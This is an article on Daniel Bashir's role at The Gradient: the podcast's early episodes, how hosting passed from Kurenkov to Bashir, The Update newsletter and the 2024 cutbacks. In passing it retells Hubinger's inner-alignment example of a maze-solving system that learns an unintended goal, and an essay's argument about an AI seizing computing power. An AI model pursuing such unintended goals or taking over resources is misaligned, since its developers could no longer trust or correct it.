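# Daniel Bashir at The Gradient: how he became the podcast's host and what he did with it

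## The Gradient and its podcast before Bashir became a regular host

The Gradient is a non-profit organisation that publishes articles and interviews about artificial intelligence. Students and researchers at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory founded it in 2017, and volunteers run it. It started as an online magazine and later added a newsletter, The Update; an interview show, The Gradient Podcast; and a Mastodon server, Sigmoid Social. The podcast released 23 episodes in its first ten months, and Andrey Kurenkov, a co-founder of the organisation, posted most of them. Daniel Bashir, one of the editors, then became the regular host during 2022 and was still making the show in January 2026.

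### The organisation and its editors

In *A Note from the Editors*, dated 1 January 2018 in The Gradient's list of articles, the founding editors explained why they started the magazine. They wrote that few people outside the field understood AI beyond the surface, that research was presented in dense technical papers, and that the popular press too often relied on science-fiction tropes. They planned two kinds of article. Overviews would explain the state of research accurately and accessibly, and Perspectives would let researchers and other experts argue a case.

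The Gradient published overviews first, including three dated 1 May 2018: one by Hugh Zhang, another co-founder, on attacks that fool speech recognition systems; one on finding structure in relational data; and one on what it means for an algorithm to be biased. Some months later the editors opened the opinion strand with a short notice, *Introducing Perspectives*, inviting social commentary and speculative forecasts as well as views on research.

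Contributors to the magazine disagreed publicly about whether the company OpenAI should release the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared misuse. Zhang responded on 19 February with an article titled "OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model". Four days later Kurenkov and two co-authors published "In Favor of Ethical Best Practices in AI Research", and on 3 March The Gradient published Eric Zelikman's "OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model". The podcast covered the same question almost three years later, and two of its guests had been closely involved.

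Bashir wrote in *The Gradient* in November 2024 that the team took in "a bit of money" through Substack, which carries its newsletter, podcast and paid subscriptions. The editors spent it on the tools they needed and tried to pay themselves a little. In The Gradient's *A Platform for Discussion and Learning about AI*, the editors ask for support to cover hosting and other expenses, and offer early access to new articles in return.

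Zhang, Kurenkov and Bashir are the three editors who matter most to the podcast's history. Zhang and Kurenkov were not the only founders. Knight-Hennessy Scholars, Stanford's graduate scholarship programme, calls Xu "the founder of The Gradient" in *Nancy Xu*, and The Gradient's "about" page lists her among the former editors.

The biographies on the "about" page are undated, and some are old. The Gradient still introduces Zhang there as a graduate student at Harvard. On his own homepage, Zhang writes that he is a member of technical staff at an AI start-up and previously did research at the company Scale AI and doctoral study at Harvard. Kurenkov is listed as a PhD student at the Stanford Vision and Learning Lab, where he worked on getting robots to handle objects, but he has since left Stanford. He went on to Astrocade, a company that lets people make video games with AI, according to Super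 Data Science Podcast's *AGI Could Be Near*. On a later episode of the same podcast, the presenter introduced him as a founding AI lead there.

Kurenkov had outlets besides The Gradient. He founded Skynet Today, which aimed to cover AI news in an accessible and informed way. Its newsletter of weekly summaries, Last Week in AI, described him to subscribers as still the main person running the publication. He also co-hosted the podcast *Let's Talk AI* and later hosted one under the *Last Week in AI* name.

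Bashir's entry on the "about" page lists him as a machine learning compiler engineer, someone who works on the software that translates machine learning programs into instructions for particular chips. In 2021 he wrote *Towards Machine Literacy*, an introduction to questions in AI ethics and governance. The entry also credits him with hosting, recording and producing the podcast and running The Update. That description fits the years from 2022 on, so the page is not a reliable source on who did what when the podcast began.

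### The first episodes and their guests

The podcast opened on 1 June 2021 with "Hello World from The Gradient Podcast!", a 22-minute conversation in which the magazine's lead editors discussed how it had started and what they planned. They had been publishing for more than three years by then. They chose a sample from MusicVAE, a machine learning model that composes short passages of music, as the podcast's theme.

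Interviews began on 19 June with Helena Sarin, a visual artist and software engineer who works with generative adversarial networks. In these, one neural network generates images, a second classifies images as real or generated, and training them against each other improves both. Sarin had written for the magazine in 2018 about how she made her pictures. The guests in July were Abubakar Abid, whose company Gradio was developing a way to put a simple interface on any machine learning model; Joel Simon, who founded the company behind the image-making tool Artbreeder; and Anna Rogers, a language researcher at the University of Copenhagen who had written for the magazine about the failings of peer review.

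The sixth episode, on 5 August, had a much better-known guest, Yann LeCun. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for helping to make deep neural networks work. Guests over the following months included Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers on YouTube, and Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher at the teaching and research institute fast.ai. Alexander Veysov talked about teaching himself AI and building an open collection of speech data, and Devi Parikh of Georgia Tech talked about generative art.

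Three of the guests, Sergey Levine of Berkeley, Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Eric Jang of Google, worked on robots that learn, which was Kurenkov's field. Six of the 22 interview guests worked or studied at Stanford, and four of them appeared in consecutive episodes during October and November 2021. At least five had already written for the magazine, including Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, whose joint article on foundation models appeared there on 20 October 2021. Bommasani came on the podcast seven weeks later, and Liang in January. Inviting people from Stanford and the magazine's contributors was probably the easiest way for volunteers working in their spare time to find good guests, and it kept the podcast close to the magazine's original purpose of letting researchers explain their work.

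### How an early interview was built

The interview with Bommasani, published on 9 December 2021, is a good example because its outline is so detailed. He was a second-year PhD student at Stanford and had helped set up the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models. A foundation model is a large model that its makers train once on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks.

The conversation ran for 94 minutes. After a minute of introduction, Bommasani talked for almost nine minutes about how he got into AI, then for about twenty about three of his papers. The first was about position embeddings, the numbers that let a language model keep track of word order. The second was about reordering the words of a sentence so that related ones are closer together, and the third was about reducing word representations that change with context to fixed ones, which are easier to interpret.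 A few minutes on his master's thesis followed, then more than fifty on his doctorate and the foundation models project: why people became interested in such models, how the centre formed, what made its long report hard to write and how he responded to its reception. The last few minutes covered his current research and then his interests outside it.

An interview with a scholar of politics followed much the same plan. Jeffrey Ding, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, first discussed how he got into AI research and his interest in China. He then spent about sixteen minutes on his study *Deciphering China's AI Dream* and another thirteen on whether "arms race" is the right term for the rivalry between states over AI. Later parts covered China's current capabilities, his newsletter of translations from Chinese and his experience of teaching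 AI to policy people, again ending with his outside interests. When the guest ran a company, the interview covered the product instead of papers. Nick Walton of Latitude talked about the origin, technical side and future of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure whose story a language model writes as the player goes, and finished with funny stories and hobbies.

Seven of the eight episodes from 16 to 23 have timed outlines. All seven reach the guest's start in AI within the first hundred seconds. Four end with life outside work; the interviews with Jang, Liang and the policy researcher Miles Brundage do not, so that part of the plan was optional. There is less evidence for the earlier episodes. The published text for episode 8, *Yannic Kilcher on Being an AI Researcher and Educator*, has only a one-line introduction, a short biography, some links and the music credit. But by October, the notes for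 Finn and for Peter Henderson, a Stanford student of both law and computer science, listed their papers, so working through a guest's publications was probably a habit by then.

The Gradient experimented with how it presented episode 18, with Upol Ehsan of Georgia Tech. Ehsan studies explainable AI, which tries to make an AI system's outputs understandable to the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. The Gradient put the recording on the magazine's own site with a full transcript, live captions, and listed sections that listeners could jump between. The notes for the next five episodes include nothing similar.

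### Safety and policy

AI safety was a minor subject in this run. Apart from episode 9, with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, the interviews that covered it most directly were with Brundage (23 November 2021) and Connor Leahy (3 February 2022), and both revisited GPT-2.

Brundage had joined OpenAI in 2018 and had recently become its head of policy research. His interview covered his writing in roughly chronological order, starting with an article for the magazine *Slate* about technology and work. He discussed *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals, states and others might exploit AI, for ten minutes. He then spent five and a half minutes on GPT-2 and publication norms, which concern what researchers should release and what they should withhold. He also discussed machine-written misinformation and a later paper on how AI developers could make claims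 about their systems that outsiders can check.

Leahy faced the same question from outside the company. He had worked on reproducing GPT-2 himself and had to decide whether to release the weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model. Almost nine minutes of the interview were about that decision. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers whose GPT-Neo models were meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, and the interview also covered his reasons for releasing a large language model openly. Nearly half an hour was then about AI risk and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, including how someone worried about powerful AI can also publish powerful models. The interview ended, as usual, with personal interests.

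Listeners who had followed the magazine since 2019 would have recognised the dispute. Kurenkov, who interviewed Brundage, recognised it too, because he had co-written one of the magazine's articles in the weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

### Who asked the questions

Brundage's interviewer is clear because the episode notes end with "Hosted by Andrey Kurenkov". Most of the early episodes have no such line, and their notes usually open with "we interview" or "we talk to", without a name. Bashir's feed, the public file that lists every episode, records which account posted each one, but an editor can post a recording in which a colleague asked the questions.

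| Episodes | Dates | Posting account | Interviewer's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 June to 30 July 2021 | The Gradient | Not in the notes |
| 6–8 | 5 to 27 August 2021 | Andrey Kurenkov | Not in the notes |
| 9 | 3 September 2021 | Daniel Bashir | Not in the notes |
| 10–15 | 9 September to 11 November 2021 | Andrey Kurenkov | Not in the notes |
| 16–17 | 18 and 23 November 2021 | Andrey Kurenkov | Kurenkov, in the notes |
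| 18 | 3 December 2021 | Andrey Kurenkov | Kurenkov, in the transcript |
| 19–23 | 9 December 2021 to 24 March 2022 | Andrey Kurenkov | Not in the notes |

The notes for the Ehsan interview, like those for most other episodes, don't name the host. But in The Gradient's transcript Kurenkov introduces himself with "I'm your host", and The Gradient's list of articles credits the piece to Ehsan and Kurenkov together. In all three episodes whose interviewer is known, then, the person who posted the episode also conducted the interview. Kurenkov therefore probably conducted the other 14 interviews posted from his account, including those with LeCun, Levine, Finn, Liang and Leahy, though three episodes are a small sample.

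The first five episodes were posted under the organisation's name, so the same reasoning doesn't show who hosted them. The notes for the first episode mention only "our lead editors", and either Kurenkov or one of his colleagues could have interviewed each of the other guests, Sarin, Abid, Simon and Rogers.

Kurenkov posted interviews less regularly in early 2022. He posted two in January and Leahy's at the start of February, then nothing for seven weeks, the longest gap since the podcast began. The next episode, number 23, was Walton's interview on 24 March.

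## How hosting passed from Kurenkov to Bashir in 2022

Bashir posted an interview with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in September 2021, and he probably conducted it. The episode notes first listed him as the interviewer for a conversation with Greg Yang of Microsoft Research, released on 28 April 2022. He and Kurenkov shared the podcast for the next four months. Kurenkov's last interview of that period came out on 1 September, and from 8 September Bashir posted every episode until at least late November.

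### The Hubinger interview of September 2021

Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He was known for his work on inner alignment, the problem that training can give an AI system a different goal from the one its developers intended. Harris (2021), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, retells Hubinger's example of a system that learns to solve mazes. In every training maze a green arrow marks the centre, so the system learns to look for green arrows, and it fails when the arrow is elsewhere.

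The Gradient's *Evan Hubinger on Effective Altruism and AI Safety* came out on 3 September 2021 and lasted 75 minutes. Its notes don't reliably show who asked the questions, because their first sentence gives the guest's name as Yannic Kilcher, who had appeared a week earlier. Whoever wrote the notes evidently copied the previous episode's and forgot to change the name.

Further down, the notes switch to the first person in a sentence about how Hubinger "joined me to talk about his views on AI safety". The "me" was originally Harris, who hosted a podcast for the website Towards Data Science and had published the same sentence on 9 June 2021 to introduce a different interview with Hubinger. The sentence therefore doesn't show that Bashir was the interviewer, even though the episode came from his account. The topics it lists, including whether humanity is likely to survive superintelligent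 AI, were also Harris's, so the notes are weak evidence even for what The Gradient's interviewer asked about. The title does add a new topic, effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good.

The posting account is better evidence. Bashir posted nine episodes between April and August 2022, and the notes for all nine name him as the interviewer. He is therefore the most likely interviewer of Hubinger too, but The Gradient didn't credit anyone for that interview.

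The Hubinger episode came within about two months of Bashir becoming an editor at The Gradient in July 2021. Kurenkov's account posted the next 14 episodes, and almost eight months passed before Bashir posted another.

### Four months with two hosts

Bashir's feed has 17 episodes from 28 April to 1 September 2022. Bashir hosted nine, Kurenkov seven and guest host Sharon Zhou one.

| Date in 2022 | Number in the notes | Guest | Interviewer |
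|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | 24 | Greg Yang | Bashir |
| 12 May | 25 | David Chalmers | Bashir |
| 19 May | 26 | Yejin Choi | Bashir |
| 26 May | 27 | Max Braun | Kurenkov |
| 2 June | 28 | Ben Green | Bashir |
| 10 June | 29 | Rosanne Liu | Kurenkov (inferred) |
| 16 June | 30 | Max Woolf | Bashir |
| 24 June | 31 | Preetum Nakkiran | Bashir |
| 30 June | 32 | Chip Huyen | Kurenkov |
| 7 July | 33 | Lukas Biewald | Kurenkov |
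| 14 July | 34 | Sara Hooker | Bashir |
| 22 July | 35 | Jack Shanahan | Sharon Zhou |
| 29 July | 36 | Sebastian Raschka | Bashir |
| 5 August | 37 | Laura Weidinger | Kurenkov |
| 18 August | 38 | Been Kim | Bashir |
| 26 August | 40 | Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage | Kurenkov |
| 1 September | 41 | Jeff Clune | Kurenkov |

The record of who did each interview is much better than for the first year, because the notes now usually begin with the interviewer's name. The notes for Liu's episode are the exception, saying only "we chat with". Kurenkov posted that episode, and its outline resembles his others, which suggests he was the interviewer. The first entry, on how Liu went into AI, has the same wording as the one in Walton's outline, and the last ten minutes are about Liu's writing and narrating *Travels with Charley*. Three of the six interviews known to be Kurenkov's also end with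 hobbies or outside interests, while none of Bashir's nine do.

The account that posted an episode doesn't always show who hosted it. Kurenkov posted Shanahan's episode, but Zhou asked the questions. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general in the US Air Force, had led Project Maven, a Defense Department programme in what it called algorithmic warfare, and had been the first director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They discussed the military's need for AI and the poor relationship between the department and the technology industry. At 31 minutes, the episode was the shortest of the 17. In the other 15 episodes with a named interviewer, the interviewer also posted the recording, so Kurenkov probably hosted Liu's episode and most of those from 2021.

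Bashir began with three interviews in a row. In the first, Yang discussed Tensor Programs, a mathematical framework, and µTransfer, a method based on it that helps researchers choose the settings for training a very large neural network by testing them on a smaller one. Bashir also asked him about fear of mathematics in machine learning and how he presented technical research. The philosopher David Chalmers then discussed whether AI systems could be conscious, and Yejin Choi of the University of Washington discussed how to give machines common sense. She and Bashir spent more than twenty minutes on moral reasoning in machines and its potential misuse.

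Kurenkov returned on 26 May, nine weeks after Walton's interview, with a guest from his own field. Max Braun led the software engineering team at Everyday Robots, a project to build robots that learn to help people in daily life. They talked for 83 minutes on topics including how to train robots in simulation and transfer the learned skills to real machines. In consecutive weeks around the start of July, Kurenkov interviewed two founders of companies that make machine learning tools, Huyen of Claypot AI and Biewald of Weights & Biases.

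Bashir covered more theory and philosophy, and Kurenkov covered robotics and interviewed the tool makers, but both discussed the social effects of AI. Bashir talked to Ben Green of the University of Michigan about government algorithms and the limits of "tech for social good". Kurenkov talked to Laura Weidinger of DeepMind about the harms that language models can cause and how to measure them.

Bashir and Kurenkov even covered the same research area in consecutive episodes. On 18 August Bashir interviewed Been Kim of Google Brain about interpretability, the effort to make machine learning models understandable to people. Kim's method, TCAV, tests how much a concept that humans recognise, such as stripes, influences a model's decision. Eight days later Kurenkov interviewed Olsson and Elhage of the AI company Anthropic, who were trying to work out, piece by piece, how language models work internally.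 They spent much of the interview on induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in a text and use it to predict what comes next.

Kurenkov hosted more often as the four months went on. Bashir conducted six of the first eight interviews and Kurenkov two. Of the remaining nine, Kurenkov conducted five, Bashir three and Zhou one. Kurenkov conducted three of the last four, including the final two, so listeners that August would have had little reason to expect him to stop.

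### Bashir alone from September

Kurenkov's interview with Jeff Clune came out on 1 September. Clune, of the University of British Columbia, works on algorithms that imitate evolution. The interview ended with hobbies, as Kurenkov's usually did. A week later Bashir released his interview with Christopher Manning, a language researcher and director of the Stanford AI Lab, where The Gradient had started.

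The next ten episodes also came from Bashir's account. His guests included Andrew Feldman, who ran the chip maker Cerebras; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the best-known AI textbook; and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, followed on 21 November. That made 11 episodes in a row without Kurenkov. Between late May and the start of September, the longest run without him had been three.

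Later episodes are consistent with Bashir having taken over as host. He interviewed Laurence Liew of the national programme AI Singapore in episode 98. In September 2024 The Gradient introduced a conversation with Davidad Dalrymple, who worked on provably safe AI for the British research agency ARIA, with the words "I spoke with". These are two episodes from a long run, so they don't rule out an occasional interview by Kurenkov after November 2022.

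The change can reasonably be dated to either 28 April 2022, when Bashir became a regular interviewer, or 8 September, when he began hosting alone.

### Why the episode numbers are misleading

Dating the change by episode number is harder, because the numbers go wrong at exactly the point where Kurenkov stops. The notes in Bashir's feed skip from 38 to 40, then use both 41 and 42 twice:

| Date in 2022 | Guest | Number in the notes | Actual position |
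|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Been Kim | 38 | 38th |
| 26 August | Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage | 40 | 39th |
| 1 September | Jeff Clune | 41 | 40th |
| 8 September | Christopher Manning | 41 | 41st |
| 15 September | Andrew Feldman | 42 | 42nd |
| 22 September | Joel Lehman | 42 | 43rd |
| 29 September | Varun Ganapathi | 43 | 44th |

"Episode 41" can therefore mean either Kurenkov's interview with Clune or the start of Bashir's run. The first repeated number made up for the skipped 39, so the numbering was briefly correct again for the Manning and Feldman episodes. The second repeated number put it one behind, where it stayed until at least 17 November, when the notes listed the 50th episode as number 49. The missing 39 doesn't by itself mean that The Gradient withdrew an episode.

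The most likely cause is that two people were preparing episodes separately. Substack gives every post an ID number, which seems to reflect when someone created the draft. Going by these numbers, Bashir drafted Manning's episode before Kurenkov drafted Olsson and Elhage's, although Manning's came out 13 days later. Kurenkov may have skipped 39 because he expected Manning's to come first. By the same measure, Lehman's draft is older than Feldman's. Bashir may have numbered Lehman's episode 42, then decided to release Feldman's first and forgotten to change the number.

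Bashir was also working well ahead by then. The identification numbers for the Green and Woolf episodes are very close together, so he probably drafted them at about the same time, though he released them two weeks apart. Careless copying was still a problem almost a year after the Hubinger episode. Kurenkov's notes for the Biewald episode include links to Huyen's essays, course and book, apparently left over from the previous week.

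### Earlier work together and the missing explanation

In April 2019, more than two years before he joined The Gradient, Bashir became an editor and staff writer at Skynet Today, the AI news site that Kurenkov founded. Last Week in AI describes the site as a place where AI experts can share their knowledge with a wider audience, which is close to what The Gradient set out to do. There is no evidence of which articles, if any, the two produced together, or of how Bashir came to The Gradient, though Kurenkov would have been an obvious person to bring him in.

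Neither host explained the change in the 2022 episode notes. The notes for Yang's episode don't introduce Bashir as a new host, and those for Clune's contain no farewell from Kurenkov. The closest thing to an announcement is a joke that doesn't mention Kurenkov, in the outline for Manning's interview on the day Bashir's run began: "yes Daniel does have a new outro with ~ music ~".

In November 2024, Kurenkov and Bashir recorded a conversation with Hugh Zhang about The Gradient's history and changes at the organisation. The 34-minute recording was released on 21 November. Bashir opens by summarising that history but doesn't mention the change of host. No reason for the change appears in either place.

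## Bashir's newsletter and editorial work, and the cutbacks of November 2024

While he hosted the podcast, Bashir also ran The Update, The Gradient's fortnightly newsletter. It stopped in September 2024. That November he, Zhang and Kurenkov announced that the organisation would scale back, and most of it shrank further than planned. The magazine published two articles in the next 19 months, and The Update had not returned by November 2025. The podcast, which Bashir intended to move elsewhere, was still at The Gradient in May 2026.

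### How the editors put together an issue of The Update

A regular issue had two main items, one on news and one on research, and the title usually named both. The Gradient's *Update #40* came out on 3 January 2023, and Bashir signed it with Derek Lim and Tanmay Agarwal.

For the news item, the editors looked back at data from 2022 instead of making predictions. They summarised Google search trends, investment, companies' use of AI and the number of research papers. Searches for "AI" had peaked in mid-December, about two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, while investment was on track to fall roughly 30%, to $47.3 billion. Most of this came from other people's reports, and the editors added only a few comments. In one, they noted that "machine learning" made up a larger share of searches in Iran, India, Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria than in other countries, which they thought might reflect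 a growing role for AI in developing countries.

The research item, which was more demanding, was about in-context learning, the ability of a language model to learn a task from examples in its prompt. A model that sees a few French phrases with their English translations can often translate the next phrase without any change to its weights. The editors discussed three papers that compare in-context learning with gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the model's errors. If the two processes are similar, a model should give much the same answer whether it sees the examples in the prompt or trains on them first.

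The papers showed that a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can carry out gradient descent on simple problems while it processes a prompt, if someone chooses its weights for that purpose. The editors pointed out that ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such weights. The experiments partly supported the idea that in-context learning works like gradient descent. When fitting a line to data, single-layer Transformers behaved more like one step of gradient descent than like other learning methods. But on a range of other tasks, in-context learning did significantly better than one round of training on the same examples.

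After a short passage on why the research mattered, the editors put three questions to Ekin Akyürek, a doctoral student at MIT and first author of one of the papers. Akyürek was most interested in whether models can find more sophisticated learning methods than copying the answer from a similar example, perhaps even methods that researchers don't know. Akyürek also said that every example in the prompt makes the model slower and more expensive to run, so training is probably cheaper for a single task with plenty of data. Lim added a comment connecting the papers to work the newsletter had covered in issue 31.

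The rest of the issue listed shorter news items and a paper recommended by each editor. Bashir chose a paper reporting that GPT-3 could match and sometimes beat people at reasoning by analogy. The test was modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out which pattern completes a grid, but it used text instead of pictures. Bashir found the result very interesting because some well-known researchers doubted that language models could reason this way. He also agreed with a critic that the text version felt harder than the original, and expected this to affect the comparison between people and the model.

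That paragraph is the only part of the issue that is clearly Bashir's own writing, because the editors didn't sign the two main items separately. A short news item in the issue quoted an article that called Tencent the owner of TikTok, and a reader pointed out in the comments that ByteDance owns it.

### Who wrote The Update, and when

Bashir was probably already in charge of the newsletter by then, since he was the only editor whose personal contact details appeared in issue 40. He may have been involved from the start: if The Update always came out every two weeks, its first issue would have appeared in early July 2021, the month he became an editor.

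He was still signing issues regularly in 2024. In February he, Justin Landay and Sharut Gupta signed number 69, as The Gradient shows in its list of popular posts. The Gradient also lists the signatures on the last seven regular issues:

| Issue | Date in 2024 | News | Research | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 18 June | AI-generated news | Open-ended AI systems | Frank, Sheng, Bashir |
| 78 | 2 July | AI in the making of *Candy Crush* | How flexibly neural networks fit data | Bashir, Landay, Gupta |
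| 79 | 16 July | Record labels' lawsuits against AI music companies | What vision-language models can see | Bashir, Sheng |
| 80 | 30 July | Kamala Harris's AI policy | Estimating causes and effects from text | Landay, Gupta, Bashir |
| 81 | 13 August | Enforcement of the EU AI Act | Self-taught evaluators | Bashir, Frank |
| 82 | 27 August | Lawsuits against AI companies | Preventing the misuse of trained models | Landay, Gupta, Bashir |
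| 83 | 11 September | Music streaming fraud | PlanSearch, a method for generating code | Frank |

Landay and Gupta worked on alternate issues, and Cole Frank and Jaymee Sheng covered the others between them. Bashir signed all but the last, which suggests that he coordinated the newsletter and the others took turns. Four of the seven news items were about law or government policy. Bashir had written about AI governance in his 2021 book, *Towards Machine Literacy*, but any of his colleagues could have suggested these subjects.

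Ather Fawaz and Jonathan Xue wrote a shorter newsletter, the Mini-Update, and signed all five issues between late June and 10 September. They had been writing alongside Bashir all summer and didn't take over from him in September. The Mini-Update had careless copying errors, as the podcast's notes had. The August issue, about AI in businesses and a new image model from Meta, went out under the title of the July issue, which was about a security breach at OpenAI.

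The writers had very different backgrounds. The Gradient's "about" page lists Landay as a data scientist at Etsy, Gupta as a doctoral student at MIT, Fawaz as a software engineer and Xue as a high school student. It doesn't list Frank or Sheng among the editors, so the newsletter also relied on writers from outside the editorial board.

### The magazine and the money

Bashir sat on the editorial board, but his work on the magazine is hard to trace. The Gradient published 11 articles between mid-April and the start of August 2022, including one by Kurenkov, and nine more between January and September 2024. None of the 20 has Bashir's byline, but the lists give authors and not editors, so he could have edited any of them.

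Bashir showed some of his own tastes in November 2024, when he published a list of the editors' favourite articles and added one he had not mentioned in the accompanying recording, "The Artificiality of Alignment" by Jessica Dai, a former editor.

Readers could support all this with a paid subscription on Substack. Sidestack, a directory of Substack publications, lists the price as $5 a month or $50 a year. Subscribers could suggest topics for the newsletter and guests for the podcast, and they received the Mini-Update. They also got articles early, but only slightly. The Gradient sent them Dai's article on 2 October 2023, five days before its publication date in the magazine.

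Free subscribers received the articles, The Update and the podcast, so they had little practical reason to pay. The Gradient had more than 62,000 subscribers on Substack in July 2026, a figure that doesn't separate paying readers from the rest. Bashir's description of the income as "a bit of money" suggests that few paid.

### The announcement of 21 November 2024

In *2023 Update*, Kurenkov (2024) counted 17 magazine articles, 26 issues of The Update and 51 podcast episodes that the volunteers produced in 2023. Bashir's two projects, The Update and the podcast, accounted for 77 of those 94 items, and he worked on them alongside his job as an engineer.

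The magazine slowed down first. It published seven articles between January and 20 April 2024, then only two more before the end of September. The Update stopped after Frank's issue of 11 September, whose research item covered PlanSearch, which Zhang had worked on.

"Some Changes at The Gradient" came out ten weeks later. Bashir wrote the text that accompanied the recorded conversation with Zhang and Kurenkov. He explained that the team had less time than it wanted and that some members were "running on fumes". The three spent less than seven minutes of the recording on the changes and most of the rest on The Gradient's history, their favourite articles and their other projects.

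The clearest cut was to the magazine, where the editors would do less editing and stop accepting pitches for unwritten articles, though they would still consider finished pieces. Bashir apologised to writers who had never received a reply. He wrote that the team had tried several ways of managing submissions and that none had worked well. He hoped to bring back more editing if the team had more time.

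The editors planned to continue The Update as before and add a section called "Best from the Community" for readers' posts. Bashir would continue the podcast at a slower pace and eventually move it away from The Gradient, because the podcast now covered a wider range of subjects. He advised listeners who wanted to follow it to subscribe through another service, such as Apple Podcasts. Sigmoid Social, the organisation's Mastodon server, would stay open as long as people donated to support it.

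### What happened to each project

The plan for The Update failed. The newsletter had already missed about five issues when Bashir announced that it would continue, and he had acknowledged only that things had "slowed down". Issue 83 was still the most recent in November 2025, so the newsletter had not run the community section. The editors did share one outside post on Substack, an article on AI agents from the newsletter *Exponential View*, which The Gradient lists under 6 December 2024. The Gradient's "about" page still includes The Update among its current projects, evidently because nobody has revised the text.

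The magazine kept to its new policy but published very little. Benjamin Spiegel's "AGI Is Not Multimodal", published on 4 June 2025, criticises definitions of artificial general intelligence that ignore the body and treat language as the model for thought. The next article appeared more than eight months later, on 18 February 2026. Feeder's *Everything you care about in one place*, which tracks the magazine's posts, lists nothing between the two, and The Gradient had published nothing newer by 20 June.

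That article, Peli Grietzer's "After Orthogonality", shows that the magazine could still attract ambitious work. In this long essay on AI alignment, Grietzer argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals and that AI systems shouldn't either. According to Grietzer, people act within practices such as mathematics or friendship, where doing something well tends to create the conditions for doing it well again. Grietzer supports this with the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics.

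Grietzer thinks AI systems built on this model could be safer. A system devoted to mathematical research would plausibly not take over the planet to get more computing power, because that isn't part of doing mathematics. Grietzer admits that the limits of a practice are not always so clear, and suggests that the limits may be more stable if a second practice handles maintenance and resources.

The podcast did slow down, to four episodes in the 14 months after the announcement, but it didn't move. In May 2026 it was still on The Gradient's Substack, under the newer title "The Gradient: Perspectives on AI", and in the notes to an episode from January 2026 Bashir still asked listeners to write to him at The Gradient's editorial address. His reason for moving it had also weakened, since only one of the four episodes, a conversation with the philosopher Philip Goff about consciousness, was outside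 the podcast's usual subject. The other three were two reviews of the year in AI and an interview with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind about AI ethics. Bashir has probably had little reason to build a separate audience for so few episodes.

Sigmoid Social has followed the plan most closely. The Gradient opened it on 4 November 2022 as a place to discuss AI, and pays a small hosting company to run the technical side. Supporters can contribute through Patreon or Ko-fi. According to mastodon.help's *Single Instance view*, the server was online on 20 November 2026, two years after the announcement, with 12,286 registered users.

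Far fewer people use sigmoid.social, which had 587 active users in August 2025 and, according to mastodon.help, 449 over the month to November 2026. Their conversations have also drifted from the server's original purpose. The most popular hashtags in one week that November included "nintendo", "elonmusk" and "discord", and only "aiethics" was clearly about AI. The editors have promised to look for another non-profit in the AI community to take over the server if they can no longer run it. If they can't find one, they will give users at least 30 days to move their accounts.
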